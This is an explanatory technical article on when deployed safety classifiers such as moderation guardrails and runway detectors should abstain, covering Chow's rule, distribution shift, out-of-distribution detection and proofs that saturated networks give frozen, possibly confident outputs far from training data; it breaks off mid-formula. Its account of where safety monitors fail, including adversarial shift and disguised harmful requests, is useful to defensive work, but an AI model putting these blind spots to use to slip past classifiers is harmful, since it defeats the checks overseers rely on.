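# When a deployed safety classifier should abstain: unfamiliar inputs, range checks and distribution shift

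## Safety classifiers, distribution shift and the option to abstain

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input, output or situation as safe or unsafe. Its label triggers an action, such as a chatbot refusing to answer or a landing system discarding a position estimate. Developers train the model on labelled examples and then test it on further examples from the same source. In use, it also receives inputs from other sources, and it labels those too unless it has a way to abstain.

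A 2026 competition measured how far a classifier's performance can fall when this happens. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, asked participants to judge whether a language model's written reasoning was safe or unsafe. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the queries given to the model, which included open requests for harm, disguised requests and harmless questions with alarming words in them. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports one entry that fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the labelled training data. Its macro F1 score was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test set. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one per class, each of which is high only if the classifier finds most examples of that class and rarely applies the label wrongly. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

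The reasoning traces in training averaged 40 to 56 steps and were in a single language, while those in the test averaged about 5 steps and were in more than 15 languages. A much cruder model, a logistic regression on word weights, scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa in validation (0.793) but higher on the test (0.500), so the validation scores ranked the two models in the wrong order. The winning team reached 0.75.

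### Two running examples

Most safety classifiers around language models are moderation models, or guardrails. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes them as models that screen prompts and responses for harmful content and decide whether the system complies or refuses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a deployed example, in which smaller AI systems screen for requests that ask the Fable 5 model to do restricted biology. When one of them flags a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. According to an Anthropic help page, these checks cover files, search results and anything else the main model reads, as well as the user's latest message, so the classifier has to handle a wider variety of text.

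The other example is a runway detector. A neural network finds the runway in a picture taken by a camera on a landing aircraft, and the system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The detector outputs a box or a set of points, so it is a safety classifier only when combined with a check that labels each output as fit or unfit to use. Abstention can still be studied in the detector itself, because its output on each image is either right, to within some tolerance, or wrong.

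### Selective classification

To abstain is to give no label and pass the case to a fallback, such as a person, a stronger model or a default action. (Anthropic's re-routing follows a verdict of "unsafe", so it is not abstention in this sense, although an abstaining classifier could use the same route.) Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, write a classifier with this option as a pair (f, g), a selective classifier. The function f gives the label. The function g looks at the input x and decides whether to let the label out:

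(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "abstain" if g(x) = 0.

Two quantities describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it does not abstain, φ(g) = E[g(X)]. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(g),

where Y is the true label and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose a moderation model sees 1,000 prompts and would mislabel 50 of them. If g abstains on 100 prompts and 32 of the 50 errors are among those, coverage is 0.9 and selective risk is 18/900, or 2%, down from 5%. Had g chosen its 100 prompts at random, it would have removed about 5 errors and left the error rate where it was. Everything depends on whether g picks the right inputs. Nor does a low selective risk mean much without the coverage beside it, since a system that answers one easy prompt and abstains on the rest has a selective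 risk of zero.

How much coverage to give up depends on what abstention costs. Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, gives the answer when that cost is known. Let an error cost 1, a correct label cost 0 and an abstention cost c. Write p_k(x) for the probability that the true class is k, given the input x. Then:

1. Answering "k" is wrong with probability 1 − p_k(x), so that is its expected cost.
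2. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − max p_k(x).
3. Abstaining costs c whatever the input.
4. The total expected cost is an average over inputs, and the choice on one input does not affect the cost on another. Taking the cheaper option on every input therefore minimises the total.

So the classifier should abstain when the top class probability, max p_k(x), is below 1 − c. At 1 − c, abstaining and predicting have the same expected loss.

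With c = 0.1, an abstention incurs a tenth of the loss of an error, and the threshold is 0.9. A prompt that is unsafe with probability 0.93 gets the label "unsafe", with an expected loss of 0.07. For a prompt that is unsafe with probability 0.7, the best label has an expected loss of 0.3, three times the loss from abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with two classes, the rule abstains on a middle band of probabilities. Here, the classifier labels a prompt unsafe if its probability of being unsafe is above 0.9, labels it safe if that probability is below 0.1, and abstains in between. The band shrinks as c grows and vanishes at c = 0.5, because the likelier of two classes always has a probability of at least one half. The rule also keeps the selective risk, which is the error rate on the inputs it answers, at or below c, because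 each of those inputs has an error probability of at most c.

In practice, letting an unsafe prompt through and blocking a safe one are seldom equally harmful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best label exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 10 for letting an unsafe prompt through, 1 for blocking a safe one and 0.1 for abstaining. The classifier should then call a prompt safe only if its probability of being unsafe is below 0.01, call it unsafe only if that probability is above 0.9, and abstain in between.

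An operator who cannot assign a loss to abstention can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that these versions lead to the same kind of strategy and differ only in where they set the threshold on each input's expected loss, with at most some randomisation for inputs exactly on the threshold.

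*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as a trained network's estimates always do. Suppose a moderation model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answers on a group of prompts but is right on only 80% of them. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c = 0.1, the model answers every prompt under the rule, and its average loss is 0.2 per prompt instead of the 0.1 it would have had by abstaining.

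Current guard models make this kind of mistake. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several of them on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. It found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but reported less reliable confidence. One of its measures is the share of examples that a model gets wrong with confidence above 90%. These are the errors on which Chow's rule would not abstain at c = 0.1.

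### Kinds of distribution shift

A model's probabilities are well calibrated only for the data used to calibrate it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. There are several kinds, depending on what has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Fog on the camera lens is an example, because it changes the picture but not the position of the runway. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use the term slightly differently, for a change in p(x) that leaves the label frequencies, p(y), the same. Their example is a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and then given paintings of cats. Both definitions fit that example, but they are not equivalent, because a change in the mix of inputs will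 often change the mix of labels too, even when the right answer for each input stays the same.

In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), does not. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) uses the standard example of influenza. Flu causes the same symptoms all year, but those symptoms are much more likely to mean flu during flu season. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies this to moderation with a hypothetical model whose traffic becomes 35% unsafe over six months.

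By Bayes' theorem, when only the class proportions change, the odds that a given prompt is unsafe are multiplied by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If the unsafe share of traffic rises from 10% to 35%, that ratio is (0.35/0.65) / (0.10/0.90), or about 4.8. A prompt that used to be unsafe with probability 0.08 is now unsafe with probability 0.30. The model still outputs 0.08, so Chow's rule with c = 0.1 still labels the prompt safe, although abstaining now has a much lower expected loss.

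New classes are the most severe case, because the classifier has no correct label to give. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". Any label it gives will be wrong, so abstaining is always correct. The same problem arises for a moderation model that sorts prompts into named categories of harm when users invent a harm that is not on the list. It doesn't quite arise for a model with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", since every prompt is in principle one or the other.

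The operator may also rewrite the safety policy, which no check on inputs can detect. The same prompt can then change from acceptable to a violation.

Shifts also differ in how they arrive. A shift is sudden when the data switch from one source to another, as between training and test at PAN, or when a camera fails in flight. It is gradual when spam patterns, users' intentions or conversation topics drift from month to month without any single day looking unusual. In an adversarial shift, someone picks or alters inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, often trying to keep the alteration too small for a person to notice. These categories can be combined with the earlier ones. For example, label shift can build up over half a year or arrive overnight with a coordinated attack.

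For simple safeguards, the most important distinction is whether a shift moves inputs outside the training range. A range check records the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in the training data, and accepts an input only if all its values lie within those limits. The accepted region is a box with one interval per quantity. If brightness is monitored, the check rejects any image brighter than all those in training.

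Much distribution shift stays within the limits of a range check. Suppose a runway detector was trained on images that were either bright and sharp or dim and hazy. The check accepts a bright, hazy image because its brightness and haziness each occur in training, even though the combination does not. Pure label shift makes some kinds of input more common but introduces no new kinds. An attacker who makes small changes to an ordinary input will also usually stay within the limits without trying to.

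The PAN data contain an example of each sort. In a sister task, on telling human from machine reasoning, one of Condrey's features recorded whether a text contained a "Final Answer" heading. The heading was present in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts. A classifier that relied on it would do badly on the test texts, but a range check would not have flagged them, because the heading was also absent from 6.4% of the training texts. The shortened traces in the safety task would have been easier to detect. If no training trace was as short as 5 steps, a minimum number of steps would have rejected the typical test trace before XLM-RoBERTa labelled it.

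An input can pass the range check and still require the model to extrapolate. The training range forms a box that includes a lot of empty space as well as the convex hull of the training set. The hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional data such as images, even ordinary test examples almost never fall within the hull.

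### Three reasons to abstain

An unusual input is only one reason for a classifier to withhold a label. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such reasons, which different research communities had worked on largely in isolation.

- **The input breaks the specified operating conditions.** Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. For the runway detector they include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, a roll of at most 10 degrees either way, clear daylight and a fully visible runway. A moderation model might have a list of supported languages and a maximum length.
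- **The input differs from the training data.** It is out-of-distribution, or OOD, meaning that it does not come from the distribution that produced the training set.
- **The model will get it wrong.** The input is out-of-model-scope, a term from Guérin and colleagues, who define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Scope belongs to one particular model. A second network with the same training data will have a different one.

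Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region inside the operating conditions, because developers are supposed to collect data that match the specification. But only 7,868 of the 12,212 runway images in their own training dataset were taken from within the permitted cone of approach. The researchers removed the other 4,344 before training their model. If a model were trained on the full set, a new image resembling one of those 4,344 would be familiar to it despite violating the operating conditions. An OOD detector would then have no basis for flagging the image, but a rule that checks the aircraft's position would.

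Classifiers often label unfamiliar inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that correctly classified 93.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they artificially brightened the images by a factor of 2, the network still classified 80.4% correctly. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as out-of-distribution (OOD) would have discarded about four correct answers for every error it prevented.

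The opposite failure, in which the network misclassifies a familiar input, is more dangerous. The same network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as familiar as inputs can be. Valentin and colleagues point out that in aircraft landing, an image can lie well within the operating conditions, and several models can agree about it, even though the network has not picked up the runway features that the task depends on.

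Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts all others, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most runs. It missed more with covariate shift and adversarial attacks.

Even the 7% probably makes the detector look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar inputs and on every input from a new class. If the two kinds of input are equally common, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If new classes make up 1% of the traffic, it catches only about 14%, because most errors are then on familiar inputs.

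While a model is running, a monitor can check operating conditions and similarity to the training data, but it cannot observe the model's scope or detect errors directly. That would require the true answer, and a system with the true answer would not need the model. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, monitors for the three reasons caught largely different errors.

Researchers usually grade an OOD detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector gives each input a score that is meant to be higher the less the input resembles the training data. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, suppose two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD input scores higher in five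 of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so an operator cannot tell from a good AUROC where to set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect in traffic where OOD inputs are rare. Its value also depends on whether the evaluator counts OOD inputs or the classifier's errors as hits, and this choice can matter. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors by how well they found OOD inputs and then by how well they found errors, and got different results.

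## How networks with bounded activations behave outside their training range

Chow's rule abstains when the probability of the top class is too low, so it protects against unfamiliar inputs only if the network's confidence drops on them. Bounded activations don't guarantee that drop. Far from the training data, the network's output settles to a constant, which may be a confident "safe", a confident "unsafe" or anything in between.

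### Saturation

A unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total, z, through an activation function. Two classic activation functions are bounded. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1. Both are steep around z = 0 and nearly flat further out. tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995, and tanh(10) is about four billionths below 1. A unit is saturated when z is on the flat part, where moving z further from 0 barely changes the output.

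A classifier might take a single input x, which ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and compute the logit 6 tanh(3(x − 0.5)). A final sigmoid turns this logit into the probability of "safe".

- At x = 1, the edge of the training range, the logit is 5.43 and the confidence is 0.9956.
- At x = 5, the logit is 6.00 and the confidence is 0.9975.
- At x = 1000, the logit and the confidence are the same as at x = 5.

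An operator who requires a confidence of 0.99 accepts all three labels, and would accept the label for any other input above about 0.84, however large. The output also no longer indicates how far the input is from the training range. The logit rises by 18 per unit of x at the centre of that range but by only about 10⁻¹⁰ per unit at x = 5, and in 32-bit arithmetic the outputs at 5 and 1000 are identical. A range check on x would reject both inputs.

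### The proof, layer by layer

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that every fully connected network with one input and tanh or sigmoid hidden units behaves this way, whatever its depth. They wanted to explain why neural networks forecast time series poorly at long range. The proof, given below for tanh, follows the input through the network as x grows towards infinity.

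1. Unit j in the first layer outputs tanh(w_j x + b_j), where w_j is its weight and b_j its bias. If w_j is zero, the output is constant. Otherwise the total w_j x + b_j grows in size roughly in proportion to x.
2. For any z, tanh(z) is within 2e^(−2|z|) of its limit, which is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z. So the gap between each first-layer output and its limit shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−κx), where κ is twice the smallest non-zero |w_j|.
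3. The second layer therefore receives a fixed set of values plus an exponentially small error. Its weights multiply that error by at most a constant, and tanh does not enlarge it, because the slope of tanh is never above 1. The second-layer outputs approach fixed limits too, at the same rate κ.
4. The same reasoning covers each further layer and then the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's values plus a bias.

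The result is |f(x) − f₊| ≤ C e^(−κx), where f₊ is the limiting output and C depends on the weights. A similar bound, with its own limit f₋, holds as x goes to minus infinity. For the sigmoid, the gap in step 2 is at most e^(−|z|) and the slope in step 3 is at most 1/4, but nothing else changes. In the worked example the only weight is 3, so κ is 6 and, by the bound, the logit at x = 5 is within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of 6.

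Only the first layer has to saturate. The later layers then receive inputs that no longer change, so their units can settle anywhere on the activation curve, including its steep part. This is why the theorem shows that the logit approaches a constant but doesn't give the constant's value. If the logit settled at 0.2, the confidence would be 0.55 and the classifier would abstain on all inputs far out in that direction.

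### Where the levelling-off begins

Dakhmouche and Gorji's proof concerns the network's convergence to a constant as x goes to infinity. They informally describe this convergence as happening "as it approaches the border of the training domain", which the proof does not show, since the border plays no part in the limit. The formal version expresses the bound through x − b, the distance beyond the upper border b, but this only moves a fixed factor from the exponential into C.

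The difference matters because a network's output can keep changing long after the input leaves the training range. For example, suppose the logit is 600 tanh(0.01(x − 0.5)), again with training inputs between 0 and 1. This bounded function is almost linear inside the training range and for some way beyond, rising from 3 at x = 1 to 27 at x = 5. It reaches 456 at x = 100, and only then starts to level off towards 600.

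Trained networks also overshoot, though by less. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted a network with 64 sigmoid units to the function x² on inputs from −3 to 3. The function equals 9 at both ends of that range. Outside the range, the network's output kept rising and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The height of each plateau depended on which hidden units were still active at that extreme, and the training data did not determine either height.

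### From one input to many

Most classifiers have many inputs, and Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved the corresponding theorem for them in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*. If the input moves along a fixed direction u, so that x = tu with t growing, the total in unit j is t(w_j · u) + b_j. This has the same form as in the single-input case, with w_j · u in place of the single weight, so the rest of the argument still applies. The output tends to a constant that depends only on the direction.

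Their proof relies on every first-layer total going to plus or minus infinity. This is true except for units whose weights are at right angles to u, where w_j · u is zero. Those units have constant output along the whole ray, so the conclusion still holds. Ziyin and colleagues give no rate of convergence. The one-dimensional argument gives a rate of twice the smallest non-zero |w_j · u|, but this can be arbitrarily close to zero when u is nearly at right angles to some unit's weights, so no single distance is far enough to bring the output close to its limit in every direction.

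The ray can also start from an ordinary input instead of from zero, as when a camera fault drives one quantity, such as brightness, ever higher while the rest of the scene stays normal. The units that depend on brightness saturate. Any others keep the values set by the rest of the scene, so the final constant differs from scene to scene.

As an input moves away from the origin in a direction that is not perpendicular to any first-layer unit's weight vector, the network's output approaches a limit that depends only on which of those units saturate at 1 and which at −1. A network with m first-layer units has at most 2^m such patterns, so the input space far from the origin divides into finitely many wedges, and the output approaches a single constant in each. Many units were between the two extremes during training, so some of these patterns may never have occurred then, and the label in such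 a wedge may differ from that of the nearest training examples.

### A cap on the logit

Bounded units also limit how confident the network can be. Write the logit as β + Σ α_j h_j, where β is the output bias, h_j is the output of unit j in the last hidden layer and α_j is its output weight. No h_j is larger than 1 in size, so

|logit| ≤ |β| + Σ |α_j|.

In the worked example, β is 0 and the only output weight is 6, so the logit never exceeds 6 and the confidence never exceeds 0.9975.

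This cap is little help in deciding when to abstain, because it applies to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. A threshold of 0.998 would require a logit of 6.21, which is above the cap, so the classifier would abstain on everything, including its training data. In larger networks the cap is usually too high to matter. With 200 hidden units and output weights of 0.25, the cap is 50, which allows a confidence within 10⁻²¹ of 1.

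### ReLU networks become certain

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which has no upper limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that the confidence of ReLU networks tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin, and that they behave worse in this respect than networks with bounded activations.

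A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because there are finitely many regions and a straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, an input that moves outward along a ray eventually stays in one region. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear function there, the gap between the top logit and the others almost always grows without limit. The softmax, which makes each class's probability proportional to e^(logit), then gives the top class a probability that tends to 1.

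The table compares the worked example with a ReLU network whose logit is 11(x − 0.5), which two ReLU units are enough to produce.

| Input x | tanh logit | tanh confidence | ReLU logit | ReLU confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 (edge of training range) | 5.43 | 0.9956 | 5.5 | 0.9959 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 0.9975 | 49.5 | 1.0000 |
| 1000 | 6.00 | 0.9975 | 10,994.5 | 1.0000 |

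Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option does not help, since a confidence that tends to 1 eventually passes any threshold below 1. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all logits by a constant, fails for the same reason, because a logit that grows without limit still does so after the division. The raw ReLU logit does keep growing with distance, so an upper limit on it could flag the last two rows. The tanh logit shows no such growth between x = 5 and x = 1000, and saturation weakens checks on hidden values in the same way.

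Bounded units do not always hide an input's distance from the training data, and unbounded units do not always exaggerate it. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each unit responds to the distance between the input and one training example, with output e^(−γ·distance²). These units are bounded too, but far from all the training data their outputs and the logits go to zero. The probabilities then become nearly equal across classes, so Chow's rule abstains. The result depends on the value the units approach, which is zero, meaning "no match", for an RBF unit but the strongest possible response for a saturated tanh unit.

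### Other measures of uncertainty also freeze

Confidence is only one way to measure a network's uncertainty, and a popular alternative is to train several networks and see whether they agree. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits*, proved that this does not escape the problem. They considered ReLU classifiers in which one feature of the input grows without limit while the others stay fixed, a kind of shift they had in mind for hospital data. They examined four measures:

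- the highest class probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally likely;
- the approximate mutual information, which measures how much of that entropy comes from disagreement between networks.

All four converge to fixed values as the feature grows. This holds for ensembles of separately trained networks and for Monte Carlo dropout, which makes many predictions with one network while switching off random units. Each member's prediction approaches a constant, so any average of the predictions does too.

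When a network's activations saturate, its score stops changing but may still be high. Suppose an ensemble of five networks receives an input with one enormous feature. If four networks give "safe" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0, the average is 0.8, so the ensemble abstains at a threshold of 0.9. If all five give "safe" a probability of 1, the ensemble accepts the label however large the feature becomes. Because the networks learned from the same data, they may well all be wrong for the same reason.

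The theorem requires every logit to respond to the growing feature in the outermost region. This condition fails, for instance, where a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large areas of constant uncertainty for most methods. These areas were less pronounced for an anchored ensemble, whose training procedure encourages its members to differ.

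### Why confidence does better on images

Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs moderately well on image benchmarks, even though these theorems suggest it should do poorly. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 across datasets and architectures. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

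Hein's theorem concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, but pixel values have fixed limits, and Pearce and colleagues note that checking those limits is trivial. An image is usually unfamiliar because of its content. They explain that a deep network learns to extract the features that separate its training classes, and an image of something else tends to contain few of those features or to combine them in odd ways. The activations in the last hidden layer are then smaller and match no class well. Both effects bring the logits closer together and lower the confidence.

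The researchers trained a small network on three classes of handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothes. In the examples they show, the last layer's activations had a length of 8 to 10 for digits and 1.3 to 3.9 for clothes. When they froze the output weights in lopsided or crowded arrangements, the network still classified more than 99% of digits correctly, so test accuracy did not reveal that its AUROC had fallen from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.74.

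To find out what causes the remaining failures, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The mean AUROC was 0.884, which is 0.116 short of perfect. They attributed 0.042 of the shortfall to confident extrapolation, the subject of the theorems, together with overlap between the training classes. They attributed the larger part, 0.074, to feature overlap, where the network maps familiar and unfamiliar images to the same place in its last layer. Networks pretrained on a large image collection reached a mean AUROC of 0.995.

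These tests were favourable, as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge. The unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets and were not chosen to deceive the network, and the training classes overlapped little. Moderation is harder, because a harmful request disguised in a new way may share most of its features with harmless ones.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern on eight datasets, including one of Amazon reviews, for which they used DistilBERT, a small language model. The outputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data, except when the inputs were adversarial. In tests on digits and small photographs, they traced the drift to internal signals that shrank from layer to layer until the network's biases dominated the output.

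This constant differs from the one in the tanh theorem. It is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% confidence in each, and the classifier abstains. A moderation model may not abstain. If 5% of its training prompts were unsafe, its output drifts towards a 0.95 probability of "safe", and Chow's rule with c = 0.1 labels the strangest prompts safe. Unequal losses can prevent this. With the losses from the earlier moderation example, where letting an unsafe prompt through has the largest loss, the classifier abstains at a 0.05 probability of "unsafe".

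Kang and colleagues instead trained their network to predict a reward for each option: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, the best constant prediction leads to abstention unless a single class makes up more than 80% of the training data. They report good results in selective classification, but cannot yet characterise when a network's outputs will drift towards that constant prediction.

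### Bayesian and density-based remedies

A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages its predictions over the possible weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to keep the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below 1 at any distance. If the last layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, and φ is the vector of features it receives, the averaged prediction is approximately σ(z), with

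z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to distance. The numerator and the square root both grow at that rate, so z approaches a constant instead of infinity. Adding this correction to a trained network requires no retraining and doesn't move the decision boundary.

The bound on confidence far from the training data is σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. If ‖μ‖ is 6 and λ is 1, the bound is 0.9999, which is too high to guarantee abstention at a threshold of 0.99. If λ is 25, the bound is 0.87. An operator can lower the bound by widening the weight distribution, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, so the classifier abstains more often on cases it would have labelled correctly.

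In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig aimed to make confidence far from the data fall to an even split between classes. They added a random component that leaves the average output unchanged. Its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance, so the square root in the formula outgrows the numerator and z goes to zero.

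The last-layer version helps a network with bounded units much less. In the tanh example, the feature is 0.905 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 5. If the output weight has mean 6 and variance 4, the formula gives a confidence of 0.973 at x = 1 and 0.977 at x = 5. Averaging lowers both confidences, but the more distant input still has the higher one because the last layer receives almost the same feature for both inputs.

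A density-based method directly estimates how common inputs like the current one were in training. Pearce and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the last layer's activations and treated low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. This raised ResNet18's mean AUROC from 0.884 to 0.926. It could not fix feature overlap, because inputs with the same activations have the same density. Modelling the density of the raw inputs avoids this problem, but Hein and colleagues note that other researchers had found that generative models can assign high density to images unlike any they were trained on.

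### When a plateau is harmless

A constant output is a problem only if the right answer keeps changing. Rocha and colleagues make this exception for functions that level off, because a saturated network then stays close to the right answer even though it has learned nothing about the function outside its training range. In Dakhmouche and Gorji's experiments, the standard sigmoid network had a mean squared error of 1.172 when it extrapolated a sine wave, which keeps oscillating, and 0.0018 when it extrapolated a tanh curve, which levels off.

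In a safety classifier, the label at the edge of the training range must remain correct further out. Suppose a classifier judges from fog density whether a runway image is usable. Past some density the runway is invisible and more fog changes nothing, so a plateau at "unusable" is correct. But if the classifier judges from brightness, and its training images ran from dark to well lit, it may learn that brighter is better and plateau at "usable". It will then accept an overexposed image that is almost entirely white. The network's output doesn't distinguish these two cases, so an engineer has to know which one applies.

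Similarly, ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly when the true function continues in a straight line. Distance from the training data therefore does not prove that an answer is wrong, and Rocha and colleagues use this to argue against abstaining based on distance. In one of their test problems, a model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone, yet distance-based measures rated those queries as the most uncertain. However, ensembles of ordinary networks got them wrong with high confidence, so abstaining would still have been better for an ordinary network.

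Rocha and colleagues also suggest that an output that levels off can be more dangerous than one that diverges, because a plausible constant does not attract attention the way an absurd value does.

### What carries over to transformers

Current language models, including most moderation models, are transformers, and their hidden units are mostly unbounded. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that approaches zero for very negative inputs and a straight line for very positive ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. Rocha and colleagues trained small GELU networks on x² and found that the outputs of 14 of 15 grew without limit in both directions. Each unit is flat on one side, but a network contains units that are flat on opposite sides, so some grow in each direction. This shows that GELU networks can diverge as ReLU networks do, but it does not prove the theorem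 about uncertainty measures for them.

Besides these units, a transformer contains normalisation layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value, then divides by their standard deviation. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the output keeps the pattern of the values but not their scale.

Normalisation restores much of the behaviour of bounded units. Suppose a network applies a weight matrix W and a bias b to its input and then normalises the result. Along a ray x = tu, the values before normalisation are tWu + b. Normalisation removes the common factor t, so the next layer receives the normalised form of Wu + b/t. As t grows, b/t vanishes and the output tends to a constant, provided the values in Wu are not all equal. The difference from this constant shrinks like 1/t, which is slower than the exponential rate with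 tanh. The constant can also vary smoothly with the direction u, whereas in a tanh network it is the same for all directions within each of a finite set of wedges.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output within a fixed bound for all inputs. If the network has no layer normalisation, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Experiments with networks of ordinary size gave consistent results. On one-dimensional problems, the outputs of networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it quickly levelled off.

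The guarantee depends on how training finds the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that the weight settings that fit a training set equally well can include some with arbitrarily large outputs, even with normalisation. A bounded output can also still be overconfident. If a final normalisation layer produces 4,096 values, their vector has a length of at most 64, ignoring the layer's learned adjustments. Two classes whose output weights differ by a vector of length 1 can then have logits up to 64 apart, enough to make the classifier practically certain of one class over the other.

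All these theorems are also limited in how they apply to text. A language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a stored vector for each, so no user can send it a token a thousand times larger than any in training. An unfamiliar prompt is a new arrangement of familiar tokens. A text can be longer than any in training, but the theorems assume a fixed number of inputs and do not cover that case. For moderation models, the experiments of Pearce and Kang are therefore a better guide than the limits at infinity. Unfamiliar text can cause errors without any extreme input value, as when XLM-RoBERTa failed on the PAN test set even though every token it received was in its vocabulary.

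## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

Most OOD detectors compute their scores from the logits or features of an ordinary trained classifier. The features are the activations of its last hidden layer. In the formulas below, a high score means an unfamiliar input. Researchers often use the opposite sign.

### Four standard scores

The maximum softmax probability is the confidence that Chow's rule uses. As an OOD score it becomes

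s(x) = 1 − max p_k(x),

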